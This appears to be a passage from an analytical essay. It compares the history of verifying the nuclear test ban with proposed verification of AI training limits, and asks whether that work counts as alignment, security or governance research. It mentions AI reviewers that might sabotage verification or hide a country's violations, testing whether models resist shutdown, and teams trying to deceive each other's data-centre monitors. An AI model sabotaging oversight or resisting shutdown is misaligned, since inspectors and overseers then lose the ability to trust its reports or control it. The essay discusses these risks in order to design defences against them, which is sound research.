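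Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then suggested how a government might hide a test. An explosion normally crushes the rock around it. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the rock only flexes and springs back, so the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this method, called cavity decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought it would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, so a 10-kiloton explosion would look like one of 1 kiloton. Small TNT explosions in cavities supported the theory, but building such a cavity is hard even when the work doesn't have to be hidden. In 1962 an American project planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

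The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would pay people to find ways around it. Hans Bethe, who presented the theory to them with Latter, admitted afterward that it implied the Americans thought the Soviets capable of cheating on a massive scale. Anyone who tests a verification system by trying to beat it may face the same suspicion.

### Vela Uniform and the worldwide network

Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it through Project Vela. Vela Uniform, the part of the project that dealt with underground tests, paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, which recorded continuously in the same format. The network's records also helped geologists develop the theory of plate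 tectonics.

Some early results made a ban look harder to police. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton bomb called Gnome in salt in New Mexico. Instruments as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, and its waves were stronger than those from a 5-kiloton test in softer volcanic rock. But seismologists first estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviets had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

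Better detection also gave seismologists more events to explain. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1962) records American and British estimates from March 1962 that Western instruments could already detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union, and that the Geneva network would raise the number to about 1,000. Without a good way to tell earthquakes from explosions, a more sensitive network would have created more suspicion.

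### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

The direction of the first movement turned out to be unreliable because background vibrations often hide it. Depth is a better clue. Nobody can drill deep enough to explode a bomb 30 kilometres down, so an event at that depth is an earthquake. Together, depth and a location far enough out at sea identify about 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes.

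For the rest, seismologists compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures waves that have passed through the earth's interior, usually P-waves, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that spread along the surface. An explosion pushes briefly from a small area, whereas an earthquake moves a much larger area of rock for longer and produces stronger surface waves. In data from Nevada, explosions had an Ms about 0.8 lower than earthquakes with the same mb. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the size of the waves, so the explosions' surface waves were about a sixth as large.

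Several seismologists noticed this difference in the early 1960s, too late to influence the negotiations. By the late 1960s, seismic monitoring was good enough for the kind of ban the Americans had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have been about ten times better.

### Three inspections or seven

The three governments stopped testing while they negotiated. In August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and its scientists began a long series of tests that they had evidently been preparing for some time. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the Soviets took it as a sign of preparations. A panel led by Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the three-year stop. A halt to AI training could have the same weakness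 if researchers kept preparing to resume.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to compromise. In letters that winter, Kennedy asked for eight to ten on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Americans later came down to seven, but Khrushchev stayed at three. The two sides also discussed sealed automatic recording stations, and happened to disagree over the same numbers, seven and three.

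Daley, who heads AI strategy at Western University in Canada, writes that each government's number of inspections was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. A simple calculation, which assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, shows why science could not settle the number. Project Vela's data suggested that about 10 to 15 events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained. If one of 15 were a secret test, three inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 47% chance. If the Soviets carried out one secret test a year for five years, three inspections a year would catch at least one 67% of the time, and seven would do so 96% of the time. Three might therefore be enough to deter a long programme of secret tests, but not to satisfy someone who feared that a single test could matter.

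Even agreement on the number of inspections might not have saved the complete ban, because it probably had too few supporters in the Senate. The treaty the three governments signed in July 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It did not mention verification, since each country could monitor the banned tests from outside the others' territory. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had assured the military that underground testing would continue. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions, about one a week.

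### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the dispute shifted from whether anyone could detect a test to how large it had been. Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales give one for each country's main test site, where Y is the yield in kilotons and log is the base-10 logarithm:

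- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The same explosion produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, mainly because the hotter rock far beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. A legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 460 kilotons, three times the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the government had not fully corrected for the difference between the sites.

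Calibration would have helped, but under the 1974 treaty the two countries would exchange the data for it only after ratification, and the Senate had not approved the treaty. American scientists outside government therefore went to the site themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had stopped testing at the time. When it resumed in 1987, it had the stations switched off during its tests, which protected the most sensitive information but prevented outsiders from taking the measurements they most wanted.

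In a joint experiment in 1988, the American and Soviet governments each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at close range, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, which let them estimate the yield without a seismic formula. The two countries added new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after they signed it.

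### The treaty of 1996

Scientists from many countries, working in the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing methods for a global monitoring system before diplomats completed the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996. Daley cites this work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. The system has about 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

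The test ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, between 2006 and 2017. The smallest, in 2006, had a yield below 1 kiloton, less than the Geneva delegates had expected their network to identify reliably. Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion but can't distinguish a nuclear one from a chemical one of the same size. Stations found radioactive xenon about seven weeks after the 2013 test but found none after the 2009 test. Inspectors could look for direct evidence on the ground, but North Korea has not signed the treaty, and nobody can demand an inspection until it comes into force.

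The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States signed, but its Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China has signed without ratifying, India and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations operate anyway, so most of the verification system exists without the legal ban it was meant to support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) described the treaty as not on track to come into force.

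### The case for early research and joint experiments

In the 1950s only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, and the Geneva delegates had to guess from one explosion. AI verification similarly has few specialists and no complete system to test. If the American government had funded seismology ten years earlier, its negotiators would at least have known that most of the 500 suspicious earthquakes were imaginary. But money alone was not enough. Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements came after 1963, when seismologists could practise on a steady supply of real underground tests. By analogy, AI verification researchers would learn most by working in real data centres.

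Governments can also learn from partial agreements. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, American–Soviet limits on weapons, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures and had replaced a weaker one. For example, inspectors once focused on nuclear sites that countries had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the inspections. Baker concludes that governments should start with an incomplete system for AI and close the gaps when leaders become willing. The nuclear record may look better than it was, because undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

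Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, urges experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, also want this preparation, because they expect a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that killed two million people, to bring Trump and Xi to negotiate directly. Leading arms control negotiators they interviewed expect no treaty on AI between the United States and China. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that verification technology isn't yet good enough to make sure China would stop.

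The test ban partly supports their view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that the 1963 treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has had no comparable experience. But after that crisis the two leaders could quickly agree only on what they already knew how to check. If seismologists had understood surface waves by 1963, Kennedy would have had a better argument for a complete ban, though he would still have needed the Senate's support.

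### Assurance and exposure

Daley draws a less hopeful lesson from the history. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying a limit may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. The country's government therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the limit use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access. Better instruments can make this worse, because software that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless records, including old ones.

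Opponents of the test ban could exploit a real uncertainty about cavity decoupling. They could assume ideal rock, a perfect cavity and no leaks, and then call any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters could point out how hard such a cavity was to build and how much a government would risk if someone discovered it. Both sides relied on correct physics. Similarly, if one engineer showed that a small hidden cluster might escape a limit on AI training, opponents could treat that possibility as proof that the whole agreement was worthless.

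Governments can break out of this cycle, however. The Soviet Union, which had refused more than three inspections a year in 1963, let American teams measure a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site in 1988. Instruments had improved, but Soviet leaders had also become much more willing to accept outside scrutiny. A government that expects its rival to cheat might never become that willing. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it could ignore the rules while Americans obeyed them. Western officials made a similar argument about Soviet society in the 1950s. But Baker knows of only a few serious attempts to violate the strongest nuclear agreements, and inspectors or intelligence agencies detected all of them.

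### Where AI differs

Seismic waves from an underground nuclear explosion cross borders, and foreign stations recorded the first Soviet underground test, in October 1961, without Soviet permission. Computation has no equivalent signal, because a data centre's power use and heat don't show which model its chips are training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can check nuclear measurements against objective physical standards, whereas no AI test can reliably detect harm in advance.

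Earthquakes are the main source of false alarms in a test ban, and countries have no need to keep them secret. But the lawful activity that inspectors might mistake for forbidden AI training happens in the same buildings, often on the same chips, and the companies and armed forces behind it want to keep it private. Daley compares this with biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and notes that missile silos are much easier to recognise. Frontier data centres fall somewhere between fermenters and silos.

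A 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive now as it was in 1974, so seismologists could improve their methods against a fixed limit. A limit on training computation, however, permits more capable models as training methods improve. Baker judged that good preparation would make AI verification no harder than nuclear verification, but he considered only training on very large numbers of specialised chips. His conclusion is therefore weaker for a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which a much smaller cluster could break.

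Inspectors would also have to act sooner. A government that detected a forbidden nuclear test a week late could still respond before the other side had used the results to build many weapons. A finished AI model can be copied in hours, so Daley wants monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. The incentives differ too. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a rival's successful test because both already had large arsenals. If the first country to build a much more powerful AI could dominate the others permanently, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley's proposal therefore assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last.

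To reduce the exposure problem, Daley wants engineers to measure what each device reveals beyond the agreed answer, and to let the inspected country check how others use its data. Daley also wants trusted experts to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, and to publish their conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Such tests might have shortened the argument over cavities if both governments had trusted the experts.

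Daley doesn't think joint testing for AI can wait two decades, as it did for the test ban, and suggests short cycles that could start with unofficial exercises. The seismic stations of 1986 are a useful model, because a private group and a scientific academy set them up two years before the governments ran their own experiment. Similarly, American and Chinese researchers could fit the same monitoring equipment to a small data centre in each country, and each team could then try to deceive the other.

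## Alignment research, security engineering or governance engineering?

If American and Chinese teams tried to fool each other's monitoring equipment in two small data centres, they would need network engineers, chip specialists and people who know how developers train AI models, but they might not need any alignment researchers. Many people who want such experiments became interested in the subject because they worried about alignment, and they disagree about what to call the work.

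### Governance, safety or engineering

MIRI treats this research as governance. It lists its technical governance papers separately from its alignment papers, and *Technical Governance Team* describes the team's research as "in service of AI governance goals". Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress treat verification as one of seven policy areas, separate from risk management. David (in Somerville) (2026) summarised the research in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, posted on the online forum LessWrong under the tag "Compute Governance".

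Other people count much of this work as AI safety research. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for that field. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as members of ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Palisade Research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists the results, covering technical research but not policy research. The list includes chips that can report what they are running, so it counts the devices that MIRI's team studies as safety research, but not research on the treaty they would serve.

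The people who build verification tools, at firms such as Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, mostly write about hardware, cryptography and inspection. The Time magazine article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) calls them "a small group of engineers".

None of these people describes the work on chips as alignment research. Casper and Mindermann define alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and a device that records network traffic doesn't modify any AI.

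Some of the confusion comes from the word "verification". Casper and Mindermann use it as systems engineers do, to mean justifying the claim that a system meets its specification. Scher uses it for anything that gives one party good reason to be more confident that another is following agreed rules. An engineer could verify, in Casper and Mindermann's sense, that a model does exactly what its maker specified, even if the maker broke a treaty by training it.

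### Three tests

Three questions sort the work better than its names do:

- Does it answer a question about the model's goals or about its owner's conduct?
- Which expertise would it fail without?
- Would governments still need it if alignment were easy?

The table applies them to each kind of work. The last column gives the part of Casper and Mindermann's list that contains the closest research.

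| Work | Question it answers | Essential expertise | Needed if alignment were easy? | Closest safety category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and finding chips | Owner's conduct | Supply chains, satellite images, intelligence | Yes | Societal resilience |
| Attestation and chips that need permission to run | Owner's conduct | Hardware security, cryptography | Yes | Control |
| Telling training from inference | Owner's conduct | Machine-learning systems, networks | Yes | Control and societal resilience |
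| Building an off switch | Owner's conduct | Law, emergency planning, hardware security | Yes, but less urgently | None |
| Checking limits on research | Researchers' conduct | Intelligence, law, machine learning | Partly | Societal resilience |
| Setting thresholds | Model's likely abilities | Scaling laws, capability tests | Partly | Risk assessment |
| Showing danger | Model's abilities and goals | Alignment, plus fields such as hacking | Tests of ability, yes; tests of goals, much less | Risk assessment |
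| Alignment research during a halt | Model's goals | Alignment | Hardly | Development and control |

The work on chips is clearly about their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from tamper-proof cameras to export controls on factory equipment. All the measures track or restrict chips, companies or people, and none involves examining a model's aims, although an official whose approval was needed for a training run might ask about them.

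If developers could make any model pursue the aims they chose, people would be much less likely to lose control of AI, and MIRI would lose its main reason for a halt. But such a model would also obey a terrorist or a dictator, so governments would still care who owned the chips and how the owners used them. Easy alignment would reduce only one of the four risks that Barnett and Scher rate, loss of control.

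That doesn't prove the tools would still be worth their cost. A government that feared only misuse might be satisfied with testing models and guarding their weights, and could ignore most of the world's chips. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can therefore support some verification research but has much less reason to prioritize it.

### Thresholds and evidence of danger

People who set a limit on training computation have to predict what a model trained with a given amount of computation will be able to do. That takes knowledge of scaling laws and capability tests, and someone could do it well without any theory of how a model acquires goals. The limit does not address the model's goals or, directly, the owner's conduct.

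Researchers who want a limit on AI development and researchers who want safer designs can use the same definitions. Casper and Mindermann reproduce a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's proposal for limits on AI. The diagram defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent in one field but has no autonomy or generality. A self-driving car that outperformed any human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but people would be very unlikely to lose control of it because it could do little besides drive.

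Casper and Mindermann use the diagram to organise research on making systems safer. Engineers can limit an agent's autonomy by confining it to a restricted environment, and its generality by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. They can also choose a model no more intelligent than the task requires. A regulator could use the same three properties to decide which systems to forbid, but would need a way to measure each one.

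Gathering evidence that a model is dangerous takes both security and alignment expertise. Testers need to understand hacking to find out whether a model can break into a computer. To find out whether it would resist shutdown, they need to understand how training shapes behaviour and how a model might misread the test, both of which alignment researchers study.

The same capability test can also serve both a safety team and an inspector. If inspectors tested a company's finished models for unexplained gains in ability, as Scher suggests, they would be measuring the models to learn about the company. Someone who had designed capability tests for a safety team could do this work with little retraining.

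### Inspectors who rely on AI

Verification may come to depend on alignment research, although the two address different problems. One of Scher's highest priorities for companies that have declared their work is to have an AI system review their code. He writes that the system must be competent, hard to trick, and not trying to sabotage the verification.

Security engineers can help guard against trickery by outsiders, but whether the AI itself would hide violations is an alignment question. A model trained by a treaty country might favour that country because its makers secretly trained it to, or because of an unnoticed fault. Inspectors would struggle to rule out either, for the same reasons that tests of a model's aims are unreliable.

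Casper and Mindermann describe the same gap inside AI companies, which increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, though nobody has verified that the supervising AI is aligned. They want research on how a less capable system can oversee a more capable one, and on combining people with weaker but more trusted AI. Inspectors could use the results. They could also use a simpler program and check samples by hand, but that program would probably miss the subtle violations they wanted AI to catch.

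The dependence is weaker for other methods. Factory registers, satellite images and network taps that compute hashes are useful without a trustworthy AI. Governments that doubt alignment will be solved soon therefore have a reason to prefer methods that don't need AI to judge anything.

### Who does the work

The sources researchers cite give some idea of the skills involved. Scher presented his paper on research restrictions at the second workshop on technical AI governance, held at a large machine-learning conference. Some of his evidence comes from machine learning, such as how much computation researchers need to test new ideas. He also cites a study of what deters criminals, a scientific review of polygraphs and a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. His precedents include the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power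 plant in the country since 1978.

Other checks need chip designers. Each advanced chip factory gives its customers the specifications they need to design chips for it, and Scher suggests that factories and the makers of design software could limit these specifications and the software to legitimate users. Officials would need someone who could tell whether a customer was designing a permitted chip or a faster AI chip, which alignment research doesn't teach.

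MIRI's team works mostly on such subjects. Five of the nine items posted on its blog between April and September 2026 are about checking chips or training. The others include a study of thresholds and an essay on whether governments would respond to a warning. One of the five, on limiting the network between chips, came out of the mentoring programme SPAR (originally the Supervised Program for Alignment Research).

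The team still recruits largely among people interested in AI safety. MIRI's *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research*, the team's guide for newcomers, assumes they have completed the introductory course AI Safety Fundamentals or something similar, and suggests how to spend their first couple of dozen hours on technical governance. The team doesn't plan to run another fellowship soon.

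A few dozen hours is enough to learn which problems matter but not to become a specialist in hardware security. The advice therefore seems better suited to people who will analyse proposals than to those who will build the equipment. MIRI may want this division of labour, since Amodo and Lucid already employ engineers.

University researchers come from a wide range of fields. A statistician and a philosopher explained the proposal for inference-only chips in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They can work out how a pause based on these chips would operate and what it might cost, but chip engineers would have to design the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite James Petrie's design for licensing chips through their built-in software. Petrie works for both the Future of Life Institute and the University of Oxford, and he also contributed to the Singapore priorities.

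These examples suggest that people from the AI safety movement and universities write many of the proposals, while engineering firms build the devices, but they don't show how common either background is. A survey of the fifty or so specialists would be better evidence and would also show how many had left alignment research for this work.

### Whether alignment researchers have an advantage

Alignment researchers who train models themselves may be better than security engineers at guessing how a developer might disguise reinforcement learning as ordinary inference, or which new training method would make a limit obsolete. These researchers would be useful on a team that tries to cheat a verification system. They could also help to choose the AI that reviews code and to judge its mistakes.

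Researchers who work on theory have less of an advantage, even when their subject seems related. One alignment paper on MIRI's list proves that programs with strong guarantees about one another's behaviour can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that each will betray the other. Governments that check one another's data centres hope for something similar. But the theorem assumes the guarantees, and verification engineers still have to find a way to get them from chips in the other side's data centre.

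Recruiting interpretability researchers to design network taps would take them away from alignment research, whereas recruiting engineers from automated trading firms, which already use programmable taps, would not. The engineers would need to learn about AI training, but the researchers would need to learn about optical cables, tamper-proofing and chip design. Advocates of a halt who want more verification work without reducing alignment research should therefore recruit mainly outside the AI safety movement.

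Someone who thinks alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time would reject this argument, because little would be lost if those researchers left. MIRI's staff largely take that view of their own earlier work. But they also expect a halt to make alignment research useful again, and the research would then need people who had kept up their skills.

### Budgets and job titles

Casper and Mindermann hope their list will guide research funding. They name hardware that proves compliance as one of a few research directions that bear on every area of policy they consider, from child safety to loss of control. An engineer could cite that when applying to an AI safety funder, but a lawyer who wanted to draft the treaty that the hardware would serve could not, because the list excludes policy research. The list also has no section on stopping a developer's training. The closest topic,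 in a companion report, is how to interrupt an individual AI agent.

The list's contributors agreed that the research was worthwhile, but that doesn't mean they support a halt. They included employees of companies racing to build the models, and some contributors may want verification for safety standards or for agreements much weaker than MIRI's.

Labels also affect what counts as safety spending. Suppose an AI company spends $60 million a year on alignment, $30 million on protecting its models' weights and $10 million on letting outsiders check its chips. It could truthfully report a safety budget of $60 million or $100 million. Anyone who compares companies, or enforces a promise to spend a certain share on safety, needs to know which items each company included.

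Work labeled alignment research doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Casper and Mindermann warn against "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that has no net value for safety. Their example is techniques for overseeing highly intelligent systems, which companies could use to build AI that people can no longer monitor reliably. A network tap is less open to this objection because it doesn't make a model more capable. Funding the security of model weights may also be worthwhile, but companies would do much of that work anyway to protect their trade secrets.

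The wrong label could also discourage useful people from applying. A hardware engineer who sees an advertisement for an alignment researcher will probably assume the job requires experience in training models. An advertisement for a governance researcher may suggest a job writing policy papers. "Security engineer" more accurately describes the skills needed to build taps, memory wipes or secure chips, and the employer can explain the purpose of the work in the next sentence.

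### The case that the label does not matter

Researchers already use one another's work without agreeing on a name for the field. Koopmanschap and Barten's work on enforcing treaties and Casper and Mindermann's list of safety priorities cite at least five of the same works on chips and verification, including *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress co-wrote. Geologists similarly used records from the seismic network that the American government had funded to police a nuclear test ban.

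Arguments about names can also distract from whether the tools work. A system that an intelligence agency can defeat is useless for a treaty, even if everyone agrees that it counts as AI safety research. Casper and Mindermann's description of chips that report what they are running is conditional on the hardware being trusted. Rival governments don't trust each other's hardware, so the most important remaining work is to make the reports believable without that condition. Security engineers will have to do most of this work.

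The strongest reason to count this work as part of AI safety is that better methods don't help if developers don't use them. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to prevent them, but that commercial incentives to do so were too weak. More alignment research would not have fixed that, but an inspector who could show that a company had skipped a known precaution might have. The argument applies even without a halt, including to rules that companies already accept.

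The choice of name matters in practice even before anyone has built the tools, because funders have to decide which budget the work falls under and employers have to advertise jobs. "Governance engineering" best suits the work on chips and off switches, which is meant to enforce rules and mostly requires the skills of security engineers. The name is a poor fit for tests of a model's aims, and a funder who put those tests in the same programme as chip registers would need two sets of experts to judge the applications.
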